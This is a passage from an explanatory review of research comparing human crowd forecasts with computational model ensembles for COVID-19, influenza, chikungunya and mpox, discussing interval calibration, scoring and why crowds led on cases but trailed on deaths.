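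The crowd's intervals for cases were much too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained 36% of outcomes and its 90% intervals contained 55%. Four weeks ahead, the figures were 5% and 38%. The 5% is two outcomes out of 42, when the intervals should have contained about 21.

The computational models were overconfident as well, but less so:

| Share of case outcomes inside the interval | Crowd | Hub ensemble | Renewal model |
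|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval, 2 weeks ahead | 36% | 43% | 43% |
| 90% interval, 2 weeks ahead | 55% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% interval, 4 weeks ahead | 5% | 24% | 31% |
| 90% interval, 4 weeks ahead | 38% | 52% | 48% |

Participants did not widen their intervals enough to reflect how much harder it is to forecast cases four weeks ahead than one. The average error of the crowd's median forecast grew more than fivefold, from 10,400 cases at one week to 54,800 at four, while the part of its score that comes from interval width only a little more than doubled. For the renewal model, that part grew almost ninefold. Participants also made their intervals narrower than the web application's default.

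The crowd could still have the best WIS because its medians were closer to the outcome than the ensemble's, by 13% at two weeks and 26% at four. But at a two-week horizon, the outcome fell outside the crowd's 90% interval in almost half of the weeks, so the interval would have been unreliable as a planning range. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening human intervals after collecting them.

Coverage was better for deaths than for cases. The crowd's 90% intervals contained 75% of outcomes at two weeks and 79% at four, while the Hub ensemble's contained 96% and 92%. So the crowd was overconfident about deaths too, but no more so at four weeks than at two.

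### How much of the lead came from the autumn

The main results cover 21 weeks of case forecasts but only 12 weeks of death forecasts, so the different periods could explain part of the contrast between the two targets. Bosse and colleagues checked this by rescoring only the case forecasts made from 14 December onwards, and report that the results stayed broadly the same.

In the later period, the crowd kept a clear lead over the Hub ensemble on cases only for forecasts one week ahead, and was practically level with it after that. Its relative WIS was 0.74 at one week, 0.99 at two, 1.00 at three and 0.95 at four. From two weeks onwards, its medians were 5% to 10% further from the outcome than the ensemble's, but its narrower intervals offset this in the score. The renewal model fell further behind, with a relative WIS of 2.31 at two weeks.

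Subtracting the later period from the published averages for the whole study gives rough figures for the first nine weeks. In those weeks, the crowd's relative WIS on cases was about 0.85 for forecasts one week ahead, 0.83 for two, 0.73 for three and 0.60 for four. At both two and four weeks ahead, more than nine tenths of the crowd's total advantage over the Hub ensemble came from forecasts made before 14 December, a period that includes the November turning points in both countries.

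Over the 12 weeks for which both targets have scores, the crowd tied with the Hub ensemble on cases two weeks ahead and scored 26% worse on deaths. The crowd's outright win on cases came from the autumn, perhaps partly because policy was changing quickly then. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the Hub's evaluation of January to April 2021, describes the restrictions in that period as rather stable.

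*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports the autumn scores for deaths, which the main comparison leaves out. For German deaths two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 234 and the official ensemble 216. For Polish deaths, the crowd scored 374, much worse than the 272 of an agent-based model from a Polish team but much better than the renewal model's 781. The crowd's weakness on deaths therefore extended beyond the 12 weeks of the main comparison, although in Germany it was small in the autumn.

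### What limits the result

The most obvious weakness is the small crowd. With about six forecasters a week, one person's opinion could noticeably move the average, and two of the authors took part every week. The results are therefore as much evidence about a few committed epidemic modellers as about crowds, though the authors' participation does not make the forecasts suspect, since they could not know the outcomes in advance. Bosse writes that he recruited people "in a very ad hoc fashion among friends and colleagues", and that the study may be better understood as a case study of an outbreak response.

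High turnover in the crowd between October and February adds to the problem. The study analysed only the combined forecasts, so it can't show whether individuals improved with practice or whether a larger group would have done better. It also provides little evidence about the value of expertise, since participants classified their own expertise and nobody checked.

The study covered only Germany and Poland over one winter, so it included only a handful of turning points, and cases in both countries turned in November. Conditions also changed during the study, as vaccination began around the start of January and the alpha variant probably arrived in both countries at about the same time.

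Another limitation is that Bosse and his colleagues evaluated these forecasts only on the natural scale, and he notes that they do not know what the log scale would have shown. The crowd's largest gain at four weeks came from overshooting less when numbers were high, which improves scores heavily on the natural scale. Its extra under-prediction might have hurt its scores more on the log scale. Bosse adds that scores varied so much between weeks, countries and horizons that different analytical choices could have led to different interpretations.

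He is most critical of the comparison with his team's own models, calling it "likely flawed" as a way of separating human judgement from modelling. Some people both built those models and forecast in the crowd, while others did only one. Because the groups partly overlapped, the study could not cleanly compare either the same people's forecasts with and without a model or two independent sources of forecasts.

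Bosse sums up the study more cautiously in his thesis than he and his colleagues did in their 2022 paper. The paper's abstract says the crowd outperformed all other methods on cases, whereas in the thesis Bosse describes human forecasts as generally on par with the Hub ensemble, slightly better on cases and slightly worse on deaths. The later wording fits the scores from 14 December onwards better and is closer to what Bosse and colleagues found when they repeated the exercise in the UK.

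## Whether the pattern held in other countries and diseases

The crowd forecast cases better than the models and deaths worse, but the data covered only two countries in one winter. Two other studies, in the UK and the United States, compared a crowd with an ensemble of computational models on both outcomes. Researchers have also tested crowds on influenza, chikungunya and mpox, mostly against simpler benchmarks than a Forecast Hub.

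### The United Kingdom, summer 2021

Bosse and colleagues repeated their exercise in the UK for 13 weeks, from 24 May to 16 August 2021. To attract more people, they ran it as a public tournament with prizes of up to £100, a leaderboard and weekly reminder emails. Ninety accounts submitted forecasts, and 21 account holders reported professional experience in infectious-disease modelling or a related field. A typical week had 17 forecasters, compared with six in Germany and Poland. Most people still submitted only once, and Bosse and colleagues made 22% of the 535 forecasts themselves.

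The government was lifting restrictions in stages at the time, and the Delta variant was spreading. Reported cases rose quickly to a peak on 17 July, dropped, and then rose again. Deaths barely changed for the first four weeks and then climbed steadily until the study period ended in September.

Some participants forecast the reproduction number and had a model calculate cases and deaths from it, but the fairest comparison with Germany and Poland uses only the direct forecasts of cases and deaths. The table shows how these did two weeks ahead, with WIS relative to the European Hub ensemble.

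| | Crowd's relative WIS, natural scale | Crowd's relative WIS, log scale | Outcomes in 50% interval: crowd / Hub | Outcomes in 90% interval: crowd / Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1.03 | 0.96 | 31% / 38% | 69% / 69% |
| Deaths | 0.89 | 0.99 | 54% / 77% | 85% / 100% |

The split between cases and deaths did not reappear. On the natural scale, the crowd was slightly behind on cases and ahead on deaths, the opposite of the earlier result. On the log scale, it was slightly ahead on both.

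None of these differences is large. The crowd's average WIS for cases was 39,300 and the ensemble's was 38,200, while the crowd's scores for individual weeks had a standard deviation of 67,000. There were only 13 forecasts of each outcome, and if the score differences in successive weeks had a correlation of 0.5, those 13 would provide about as much information as four independent comparisons. Bosse and colleagues conclude that the UK results do not directly support the earlier pattern but are not strong evidence against it, which seems right.

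The winner on cases depended on the scale because the Hub ensemble usually forecast fewer cases than the crowd. Its forecasts were therefore further below the outcome than the crowd's while cases were rising, and closer to it when both were too high after the peak. The log scale gave more weight to the rise in June and July. On the natural scale, the weeks around the peak dominated the average, especially the forecasts made on 19 July for the week ending 31 July, when every method predicted far too many cases.

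This was the reverse of what had happened in Germany the previous November, when the crowd overshot the peak less than the models did. News about policy may have improved the crowd's forecasts in Germany but worsened them in the UK. Participants who had heard about the German lockdown had a reason to expect fewer cases. In England, the last restrictions ended on 19 July, the day of those very poor forecasts, so anyone who considered the reopening had a reason to expect more. Nobody asked the participants for their reasoning, so this is a guess.

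The UK results differ most clearly from the earlier study at four weeks ahead. In Germany and Poland, the crowd had its largest lead on cases at that horizon, with a relative WIS of 0.70. In the UK, the Hub ensemble beat every version of the crowd forecast at four weeks. The crowd's relative WIS was between 1.21 and 1.30 on the natural scale and between 1.02 and 1.06 on the log scale.

### Why the UK death forecasts are hard to interpret

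The share of reported cases that ended in death was probably changing quickly during the study. Vaccination and earlier infections were lowering it. The European Football Championship shifted infections towards younger people, who are less likely to die. Delta may have raised the share, although estimates of its severity relative to earlier variants differed.

Any model that calculates deaths from cases can be wrong when the ratio of deaths to cases changes. Suppose a model estimates from recent weeks that 0.4% of reported cases end in death. If 250,000 people test positive, it forecasts 1,000 deaths. If the true share has dropped to 0.2%, there will be 500 deaths, and the forecast will be double the actual number even though the case count was right.

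Bosse and colleagues suggest that some Hub models may have adjusted to the new ratio more slowly than people did, but they did not examine the individual models to check. Their own software offers an example. It used a fixed ratio to convert participants' forecasts of the reproduction number into deaths, and its forecasts scored about twice as badly as the Hub ensemble's. But by the end of the study the Hub ensemble was the median of about ten forecasts, which a few models with an outdated ratio would not have moved much, so the explanation works only if a substantial share of the models had this problem.

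The crowd made a related mistake. After cases peaked in July, all the methods predicted that deaths would fall too, and from mid-August their forecasts were all too low. People could evidently use cases to predict deaths, but doing so that summer led them to underestimate deaths.

Deaths may also have been unusually easy to forecast. During the study they had a flat stretch and a steady rise but no peak, whereas the German and Polish study included peaks in deaths that the crowd missed or forecast badly. Narrow intervals carry little risk when the trend is steady. The Hub ensemble's intervals for deaths were too wide, since its 90% intervals contained every outcome and its 50% intervals contained 77%. Their width accounted for most of the ensemble's penalty on the log scale. The crowd's narrower intervals were closer to the right size for that summer, but they might have looked overconfident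 if the trend had changed suddenly.

The UK crowd's forecasts were part of the Hub ensemble they were compared with, which complicates the comparison on both outcomes. In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd had improved the ensemble on average, so the UK ensemble may have been slightly harder to beat than the models alone. Removing one of its nine or ten forecasts could easily move a score of 0.99 or 1.03 to the other side of 1. But including the crowd probably could not hide a gap as large as the 26% by which the crowd had trailed on deaths in Germany and Poland.

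The larger crowd also let Bosse and colleagues roughly test whether expertise helped. They built separate ensembles from the self-described experts and from everyone else, including forecasts made by either method. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts' average WIS was 42,700 and the others' was 43,100. For deaths, the experts scored better on the natural scale and worse on the log scale. In all four comparisons, the two groups pooled together scored better than either group alone. This is some evidence for including both groups, but a typical week had about eight experts and ten or eleven others, so the results are very little evidence about which group is better.

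### Two readings of the same American surveys

In the United States, between January and June 2021, McAndrew and colleagues compared a crowd of 68 Metaculus members and 323 Good Judgment Open users with 46 computational models from the US Hub. Their six monthly surveys produced only 12 outcomes that both the crowd and the models had forecast: six weekly case counts and six weekly death counts. The forecasts were for two weeks ahead in the first four surveys and three weeks ahead in the last two. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only crowd predictions made by the Hub's Monday deadline.

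The two ensembles performed similarly on both cases and deaths. The crowd's median was closer to the true number of cases more often than the models' median was. For deaths, the more accurate ensemble varied from survey to survey, and the crowd's forecasts were too high from January to March and too low in April. Individual people scored slightly worse than individual models on average, so the human ensemble matched the model ensemble only because combining forecasts helped the people more.

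In their UK paper, however, Bosse and colleagues cite this study as finding the crowd comparable to the models on cases and worse on deaths. They probably based that summary on a secondary analysis, in which McAndrew and colleagues weighted forecasters by their past accuracy. In that analysis, the models did better than the crowd on deaths, and the crowd did noticeably badly in the second and fourth surveys. But the crowd alone also did worse than the models on cases, so the analysis doesn't show the split that Bosse and colleagues report. The analysis also depended heavily on estimated data, because the average human forecaster had missed 71% of the forecasts by the Hub's deadline and the researchers had to fill in the gaps statistically before calculating weights.

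Two other passages in the American paper may have contributed to the summary. Adding human forecasts to the models improved forecasts of cases but not of deaths, and the discussion gives a reason why models often forecast deaths better. Both passages fit the German and Polish pattern, but neither changes the main result that the crowd and the models, taken separately, forecast deaths about equally well.

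A second paper on the same surveys came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, compared only the medians and expressed each error as a percentage of the outcome:

| | Crowd's median closer than the Hub's | Crowd's mean error | Hub's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
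| Cases | 3 of 6 | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| Deaths | 4 of 6 | 7% | 10% |

Compared with the Hub, the crowd was level on cases and a little ahead on deaths. But its lead on deaths came from four of six comparisons, and if the two were equally accurate, the crowd would win at least that many about a third of the time. Codi and colleagues call their result contrary to the German and Polish one because the crowd forecast deaths more accurately than cases. The Hub's errors were also about three times as large for cases as for deaths, however, so that difference reflects deaths being easier to predict in percentage terms.

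The papers' results could differ partly because only the first scored the intervals as well as the medians. The papers also matched the dates of human and model forecasts differently. McAndrew and colleagues cut off the human predictions at the Hub's deadline, while Codi and colleagues chose human and model forecasts made within two days of each other on average. With six outcomes of each kind, small choices like these can change which side appears ahead. The surveys are reasonable evidence that neither side had a large advantage, but not of much more.

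The crowd's accuracy also varied widely between surveys. Codi and colleagues report that its median forecast of cases was off by 58% in the first survey, 73% in the fifth and 15% in the last. For deaths, the median was off by less than 0.5% in two of the six surveys. The combined median was still closer to the truth than 62% of individual predictions across all questions, and 75% of those about deaths.

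### The first Omicron wave

From November 2021 to March 2022, a period of much faster change, Metaculus and the Virginia Department of Health ran a tournament in which 129 people made 8,355 predictions. The crowd's combined case forecasts were about as accurate as the US Hub ensemble's from one to four weeks ahead, and slightly better at one week. Both underestimated the peak of the Omicron surge, and the crowd then tended to overestimate cases as the surge declined.

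The questions may have reduced the crowd's accuracy, because each capped the values people could forecast, and in one round reported cases rose above the cap. The tournament's regular questions covered cases, hospital admissions and vaccinations but not deaths, so it can't test the split between cases and deaths. It does extend the finding that the crowd was roughly as accurate as the models to one of the pandemic's most difficult periods.

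Forecasters also caught an error in a model-based estimate. On 20 December, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Omicron had made up 73% of infections in the week to 18 December (interval 34% to 95%). People on Metaculus objected that the variant could not have grown that fast. The CDC later revised the figure to 22.5%, below its original interval.

### Influenza

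Before the pandemic, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, tested a crowd over two American flu seasons. They built a website called Epicast, where participants could forecast the percentage of patients visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms, both for the whole country and for each of ten regions. The site showed each participant the current season's curve so far and the curves of past seasons, and the participant drew the rest of the current curve by hand.

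Forty-eight volunteers took part in 2014–15, with an average of 16 active each week, and 23 took part in 2015–16, with an average of 12. They could not see each other's predictions. Farrow and colleagues read each target, such as the value two weeks ahead or the height of the season's peak, off every participant's curve and took the median.

Epicast compared its crowd with four statistical systems that had done well in the CDC's flu forecasting contests, two in each season. All relied on the shape of past seasons. Empirical Bayes generated many altered versions of past curves and gave most weight to those that fitted the current data. Pinned Spline joined the current data to the average of past seasons with a smooth line. Stat was a weighted combination of several methods, including Empirical Bayes and Pinned Spline. ArcheFilter took a typical season and shifted and stretched it to fit. None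 of the four modelled how flu spreads, so Epicast provides no evidence about how crowds compare with mechanistic models.

Farrow and colleagues checked whether the crowd or the system was closer to the outcome in each region and week. The crowd's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the crowd was closer. The table shows whether that rate was above one half, and whether the difference was significant at the 1% level in a sign test.

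| Opponent | Season | All targets | One to four weeks ahead | Timing and height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes | 2014–15 | Above half, significant | Above half, significant | Not below half |
| Pinned Spline | 2014–15 | Above half, significant | Above half, significant | Above half, significant |
| Stat | 2015–16 | Above half | Above half | Not below half |
| ArcheFilter | 2015–16 | Above half, significant | Above half, significant | Below half |

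The crowd's forecasts one to four weeks ahead were more often closer than those of each of the four systems. Its advantage was less certain against Stat, the only system that was itself an ensemble, so some of the crowd's wins over the other three may come from averaging. The sign test also treats every week as independent, which Farrow and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely, so it probably overstates the statistical significance of the results.

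The crowd's point predictions for the timing and height of the peak did fairly well, but its probabilities did not. Farrow and colleagues scored the probabilities with a logarithmic score that counted the probability given to outcomes close to the true one. On this score, the crowd matched or beat the statistical systems in forecasts of the next four weeks, but the systems beat it almost every time in forecasts of the peak.

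Epicast's poor scores for the peak are partly a result of how it produced its probabilities. Each participant drew a single curve and could not say how sure they were. The software treated disagreement between participants as uncertainty, placing a bell-shaped distribution around the median that was wider when the curves were further apart. If everyone thought that one outcome was 60% likely, everyone would draw it, and the combined forecast would look almost certain. The poor scores may therefore reflect this conversion more than what people believed.

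Epicast was one of two winners of the CDC's contest in 2014–15 and one of three in 2015–16, alongside Stat and ArcheFilter. But its predictions were within 10% of the outcome just under half the time one week ahead, and about a quarter of the time four weeks ahead. The figures it was predicting were also revised after publication. In one region, the first published figure for a week in January 2015 was 6.2%, which later reports reduced to 5.0%.

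*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of expert judgement on another flu season, run at a forecasting workshop in November 2024. The 114 participants, mostly public health officials and epidemiologists, had five minutes to predict what share of Pennsylvania's flu cases that winter would be of the H3 type, which often causes worse symptoms, and another five to predict the state's peak number of hospital admissions.

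The H3 share turned out to be 40%. The experts had given a probability of 0.25 to the range containing that figure, and a simple computational model had given it 0.06. Admissions peaked at 4,318, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons. The model had given a number like that a probability of only 0.07, and the experts had given it 0.05.

Hoyt and colleagues stress that the model also put a probability of 0.21 on a peak below 200 admissions, which the experts sensibly put at 0.03. That is a fair criticism of the model, but the experts' better judgment on this point didn't improve their forecast of what happened. Their probabilities were more concentrated than the model's, which helps a forecast when the outcome is ordinary but hurts it when the outcome is a record. Each side won one of the two questions, which is too little evidence to favour either.

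### Chikungunya

Farrow and colleagues also used Epicast in a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that was then spreading in the Americas for the first time. Once a month from August 2014 to January 2015, a group of 12 experts drew the cumulative number of cases they expected in each of 55 countries and territories.

Accuracy was much worse than for flu. One week ahead, fewer than a third of the predictions were within 10% of the reported number, and ten weeks ahead, more than half were off by over 50%. The contest's data arrived irregularly, and the participants had no past seasons to look at. Because the target was a running total, an error in one week carried over into all later weeks.

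In their UK paper, Bosse and colleagues say that the crowd did worse than computational models at predicting chikungunya. The evidence is less direct than this suggests, because Farrow and colleagues did not score any model on the same targets. They report only that their entry was not among the contest's six winners and that they had been told it was in the top quarter of submissions. If that ranking is right, the crowd lost to the best entries but beat most of the others.

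The result also complicates a common argument for using human forecasters. Farrow and colleagues say that human judgement has an advantage when an event has little precedent, because people can draw on general knowledge when a model has nothing to learn from. Yet they also conclude that Epicast suits regular events with plenty of past data. Both could be true if a lack of precedent makes human forecasts less accurate but reduces the accuracy of models more. Testing that would require a crowd and serious models to forecast the same numbers during a new outbreak.

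### Mpox, 2022

The mpox outbreak of 2022 nearly provided that test, but serious models were missing. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports surveys of disease-modelling specialists from early 2020. The surveys showed that experts could provide numerical estimates early, but few public predictions from computational models were available for comparison.

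McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues posted six questions on Metaculus within two weeks of the first mpox case reported in London (*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, 2024). Between May and July 2022, 442 people made 1,275 forecasts, including revisions. They predicted the number of cases in each of Europe, the United States and Canada by 1 July, the number of US states with a case by the same date, and the number of countries with a case by 31 July. They also predicted whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency.

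The researchers compared the crowd with three deliberately simple models. The first was a random walk, which predicts no change from the latest count. The second continued a linear trend, and the third assumed a constant doubling time. The researchers describe these models as sketches of how a person might extend the data, not as serious attempts to predict the outbreak.

From two to eight weeks ahead, the crowd beat the linear, doubling-time and random-walk models on both the error of its median forecast and the weighted interval score (WIS). One week ahead, it beat the linear and doubling-time models but lost to the random walk.

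This result is weaker than it first appears. A total number of cases can only go up, apart from corrections, but the random walk puts half its probability on a decrease. This matters little over a week, when the total hasn't had time to grow much, but a great deal over eight weeks of an expanding outbreak. The doubling-time model was a more suitable comparison, but at the longer horizons its growth estimate was based on only a handful of weekly counts. However, the researchers fitted the models afterwards, using data that may have included corrections unavailable to the forecasters, which would have favoured the models.

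Most forecasters underestimated the outbreak. Averaged across people, the median predictions were too low on all five numerical questions until shortly before the answers were known, when the predictions for Canada became too high. People seem to have stayed close to the latest figures. For the three questions on case totals, the correlation between the value a person considered most likely and the latest reported total was between 0.72 and 0.76 at one to three weeks ahead.

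The crowd may have scored well despite this because its forecasts were so wide. Metaculus asked for the case totals on a logarithmic scale, where a curve that looks narrow can cover a very wide range of case counts. The upper tail of the combined forecast therefore reached the true total even when most people expected far fewer cases. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that many participants did not intend such wide forecasts. The crowd's lead over the random walk tended to be larger on the questions that used a logarithmic scale, but with five questions, chance could easily have produced the difference.

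Forecasts were also too wide at the lower end. One week before the deadline for the Canadian question, the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance to a total below 38, although Canada had already reported 260 cases. Metaculus did not allow participants to give any value a probability of zero, and the combined forecast averaged their probabilities, so it kept any probability they had left on impossible totals. This error hurts accuracy most one week ahead, when a good forecast should be narrow, and may help explain why the combined forecast did worse than the random walk.

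The crowd could be slow to react to an event that depended on a decision. Its median forecast that the World Health Organization would declare an emergency was 39% three weeks before the declaration on 23 July and 40% one week before. The 40% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The models made no forecast on this question.

### All the comparisons together

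The table below lists the models each crowd was compared with, because those models differ more than the results do. A crowd that beats a Hub ensemble has beaten the combined work of several teams, whereas the mpox models are only three short formulas. The two papers on the American surveys of 2021 count as one piece of evidence.

In all of these studies, people who had organised the crowds also helped evaluate them, and employees of the forecasting platforms co-wrote the American and mpox papers. This could have influenced which comparisons they ran and emphasised, but it is no reason to distrust the scores, because the outcomes are public. Researchers sometimes disagreed about what a result meant, as the two readings of the American surveys show.

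The crowd studies were also short. Bosse and colleagues point out that most struggled to keep their participants, while the COVID-19 Hubs collected model forecasts continuously for almost three years. A tie over 13 weeks therefore doesn't show whether a crowd could match the models for as long as a health agency might need forecasts.

| Study | Outcome | Opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues, COVID-19 in Germany and Poland, 2020–21 | Cases | Hub ensemble | Crowd |
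| | Deaths | Hub ensemble | Models |
| Bosse and colleagues, COVID-19 in the UK, 2021 | Cases, two weeks ahead | Hub ensemble, including a crowd forecast | Models on the natural scale, crowd on the log scale, both narrowly |
| | Deaths, two weeks ahead | Same | Crowd on the natural scale, level on the log scale |
| McAndrew and colleagues, COVID-19 in the US, 2021 | Cases and deaths | Ensemble of Hub models | About level on both |
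| Codi and colleagues, same surveys, medians only | Cases | Hub ensemble | Level |
| | Deaths | Hub ensemble | Crowd, narrowly |
| Metaculus tournament, Omicron wave, 2021–22 | Cases | Hub ensemble | About level |
| Farrow and colleagues, US influenza, 2014–16 | One to four weeks ahead | Four statistical systems | Crowd, less clearly against Stat |
| | Timing and height of the peak | Same | Mixed on point predictions, systems on probabilities |
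| Farrow and colleagues, chikungunya, 2014–15 | Cumulative cases | Other contest entries | Not among six winners, reportedly in the top quarter |
| Hoyt and colleagues, influenza in Pennsylvania, 2024–25 | Share of H3 cases | One simple model | Experts |
| | Peak hospital admissions | Same | Model, narrowly |
| McAndrew and colleagues, mpox, 2022 | Two to eight weeks ahead | Three simple models | Crowd |
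| | One week ahead | Same | Random walk |

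## Why the crowd might lead on cases and models on deaths

Bosse and colleagues gave two reasons why the crowd did better on cases and the models did better on deaths in Germany and Poland. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can calculate many of the coming deaths from cases already reported. Cases often change direction because of new restrictions, testing rules or behaviour, which people can read about and many models leave out. Both reasons are plausible, but the split did not clearly reappear in the UK or the United States, so a good explanation should also cover when to expect it.

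### Calculating deaths from past cases

The convolution model that Bosse and colleagues added in December 2020 forecasts deaths with the equation

$$D_t = f \sum_{k \ge 0} g_k \, C_{t-k}$$

D is the expected number of deaths reported on day t, and C is the number of cases reported k days earlier. The case fatality ratio, f, is the share of reported cases that end in death, and g_k is the share of those deaths reported k days after the case. The sum is a "convolution" because it spreads each day's cases over later days. Cases are a leading indicator, meaning that they change before deaths do.

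Suppose a country reports 100,000, 150,000 and 120,000 cases in three successive weeks, and the third week has just ended. The model assumes that 1% of reported cases end in death, always two weeks after the report.

| Week | Reported cases | Deaths according to the model | Deaths if the ratio halves from week 2's cases on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (just ended) | 120,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Not yet known | 1,500 | 750 |
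| 5 | Not yet known | 1,200 | 600 |
| 6 | Not yet known | 1% of week 4's cases | 0.5% of week 4's cases |

If the ratio stays at 1%, the peak of 1,500 deaths in week 4 is already settled, because the people who will die have already tested positive. But deaths in week 6 depend on cases in week 4. If those cases could plausibly range from 80,000 to 180,000, deaths could range from 800 to 1,800.

A model that uses only past deaths, as the renewal model did, would miss the peak. If deaths rose from 800 in week 2 to 1,000 in week 3, the same growth rate gives 1,250 in week 4, which is too low, and about 1,560 in week 5, which is too high.

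Real delays vary, so the advantage fades gradually. Suppose a quarter of deaths come after one week, half after two and a quarter after three. The forecast for week 4 is 1% of (30,000 + 75,000 + 25,000), or 1,300 deaths, and still needs no forecast of cases. But cases that nobody has counted yet make up a quarter of the weight for week 5 and three quarters for week 6.

The German and Polish scores support this account. Bosse and colleagues built the renewal and convolution models with the same software, and the models differed mainly in that only the convolution model used cases to forecast deaths. Its WIS was lower than the renewal model's by 14% at one week, 32% at two, 25% at three and 20% at four. Both are single models, so averaging can't explain the gap. The convolution model's uncertainty also widened rapidly at longer horizons, where it relied on uncertain forecasts of cases.

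The calculation fails if the fatality ratio changes, as it probably did in the UK in the summer of 2021. In the last column of the table, the ratio halves to 0.5% for everyone who tests positive from week 2 on, so the model's forecasts for weeks 4 and 5 are double the outcome. If the model estimates the ratio from recent data, it will also be slow to adjust. With a four-week window and steady cases, its estimate would still be about 0.88% after one week of deaths at the new ratio, and 0.75% after two. If this explanation is right, models should lead on deaths only while the ratio is fairly stable.

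### Whether people use the same signal

The usefulness of cases for forecasting deaths only partly explains the models' lead, because people could see the case numbers too. People must also have used those numbers less effectively than the models did. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to intuit exactly how cases relate to deaths. McAndrew and colleagues say they don't know whether participants in their American surveys considered cases at all, since the questions didn't prompt them to. They propose a controlled experiment in which people forecast one series while seeing a second, related series.

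*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the Hub's evaluation of January to April 2021, allows a rough check because it includes a simple extrapolation rule. If the last three weekly counts rose or fell throughout, the rule continued the latest growth rate. Otherwise it predicted no change. The rule used only those counts, so a forecaster who beat it easily on deaths had probably found useful information outside the death counts. The table gives the average WIS for forecasts two weeks ahead. The official ensemble included the crowd.

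| | Extrapolation rule | Crowd | Official ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 14,679 | 13,607 | 12,734 |
| Polish cases | 22,165 | 17,408 | 16,241 |
| German deaths | 490 | 323 | 225 |
| Polish deaths | 284 | 181 | 137 |

On deaths, the crowd's WIS was 34% lower than the rule's in Germany and 36% lower in Poland, so people were doing more than continuing the trend. The ensemble's WIS was 54% and 52% lower than the rule's. On cases, the ensemble improved on the rule by only 13% and 27%. We would expect this pattern under the leading-indicator explanation if people used the signal in case counts, but less well than the models did. However, the models could also draw on hospital data or better estimates of the current trend, so we can't tell from the scores whether case counts explain the ensemble's lead on deaths.

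The contrast was weaker in the autumn. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the official ensemble's two-week-ahead forecasts beat the same rule by 4% on German cases and 12% on German deaths. German deaths rose for most of that period, and a leading indicator adds little to extrapolation while the trend continues.

### Why cases are harder, and what people might add

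Case forecasts get worse quickly as the horizon lengthens, whether they come from a crowd or from models. Between one and two weeks ahead in early 2021, the official ensemble's WIS for cases grew 2.7-fold in Germany and 3.7-fold in Poland, while the crowd's grew 2.5-fold and 3.8-fold. For deaths, neither forecaster's WIS grew more than 1.6-fold in either country. When the Hub's organisers pooled the results from the autumn and early 2021, they found that the ensemble clearly beat the baseline and individual models on deaths even at longer horizons. On cases, it did so only at one week and, to a lesser degree, at two.

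People may have had an advantage over models that hold Rt constant. A person who reads that schools will close on Monday can lower her case forecast before the effect shows up in the data. She can also allow for a change in who gets tested, which affects the number of reported cases but not the number of infections.

Many of the Hub's models could not make such adjustments. In early 2021, none of them used mobility or social media data, only one explicitly accounted for vaccination, and four accounted for more than one variant in at least some weeks. In the Hub's list of model features, the crowd has ticks in brackets for restrictions, testing, variants and age. The brackets are appropriate because nobody recorded whether participants had considered any of these factors.

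If news explains the crowd's lead, the lead should shrink when there is little news about policy. Restrictions were fairly stable in early 2021, and the crowd lost its lead on cases two weeks ahead, with a WIS 7% worse than the official ensemble's in both countries. But eight of the twelve forecast dates behind this result are also in the study by Bosse and colleagues, so it is partly the same evidence as the crowd's weaker showing after mid-December.

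The alpha variant fits this explanation less well. It caused a rebound in cases in March 2021, and public health agencies were publishing its share of infections. Participants could have used those figures to anticipate the rebound, yet over the whole period they did no better than the ensemble.

Models can also include local knowledge. The best forecasts of Polish cases two weeks ahead came from MOCOS, an agent-based model from a Polish team, with a WIS of 11,380 against the crowd's 17,408. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes MOCOS as one of the models most carefully tuned to national conditions, and it was one of the four models that allowed for several variants. Most people in the crowd were in the UK. This result suggests that accuracy depends on whether a forecast includes relevant information, which a modeller who knows the country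 can build into a model.

### Chance, the people taking part and averaging

Chance is a plausible alternative to all these explanations. If every comparison were a coin toss, a crowd would finish ahead on cases and behind on deaths in a quarter of studies. Three studies compared a crowd with a Hub ensemble on both, and at least one of the three would show this pattern 58% of the time by chance alone. This calculation doesn't account for the size of the gaps. A 26% deficit on deaths is harder to attribute to chance than a narrow loss, though it came from only 12 weeks of forecasts in two countries.

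Crowd composition better explains differences between studies than the split between cases and deaths within one study. The German and Polish crowd was small and included many epidemiologists, whereas the UK crowd was larger and less specialised. But the same pool of people forecast both cases and deaths, so their general skill should have affected both in the same way. Composition could explain the split only if participants had skills that suited one target, such as a good sense of policy but a poor sense of delays.

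If a lack of knowledge about delays were the problem, experts should have had an advantage on deaths. Bosse and colleagues found no consistent advantage in the UK, where which group did better on deaths depended on the scale. The experts' 90% intervals contained 77% of case outcomes, against 54% for non-experts, but the two groups' intervals did equally well on deaths.

Averaging probably explains part of the crowd's lead over the renewal model. It can't explain why the same crowd beat the Hub ensemble on cases and lost to it on deaths, since the Hub ensemble was also an average. The convolution model narrowly beat the crowd on deaths at one and two weeks without any benefit from averaging. Its lead is too small to mean much alone, but it is in the direction the leading-indicator explanation predicts.

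### Adding people to an ensemble of models

A head-to-head score shows which forecast was closer to the outcome, but the losing forecast can still contain useful information. Adding it to an ensemble tests for that information more directly. If a crowd uses information that the models lack, adding its forecast to an ensemble of models should improve the ensemble.

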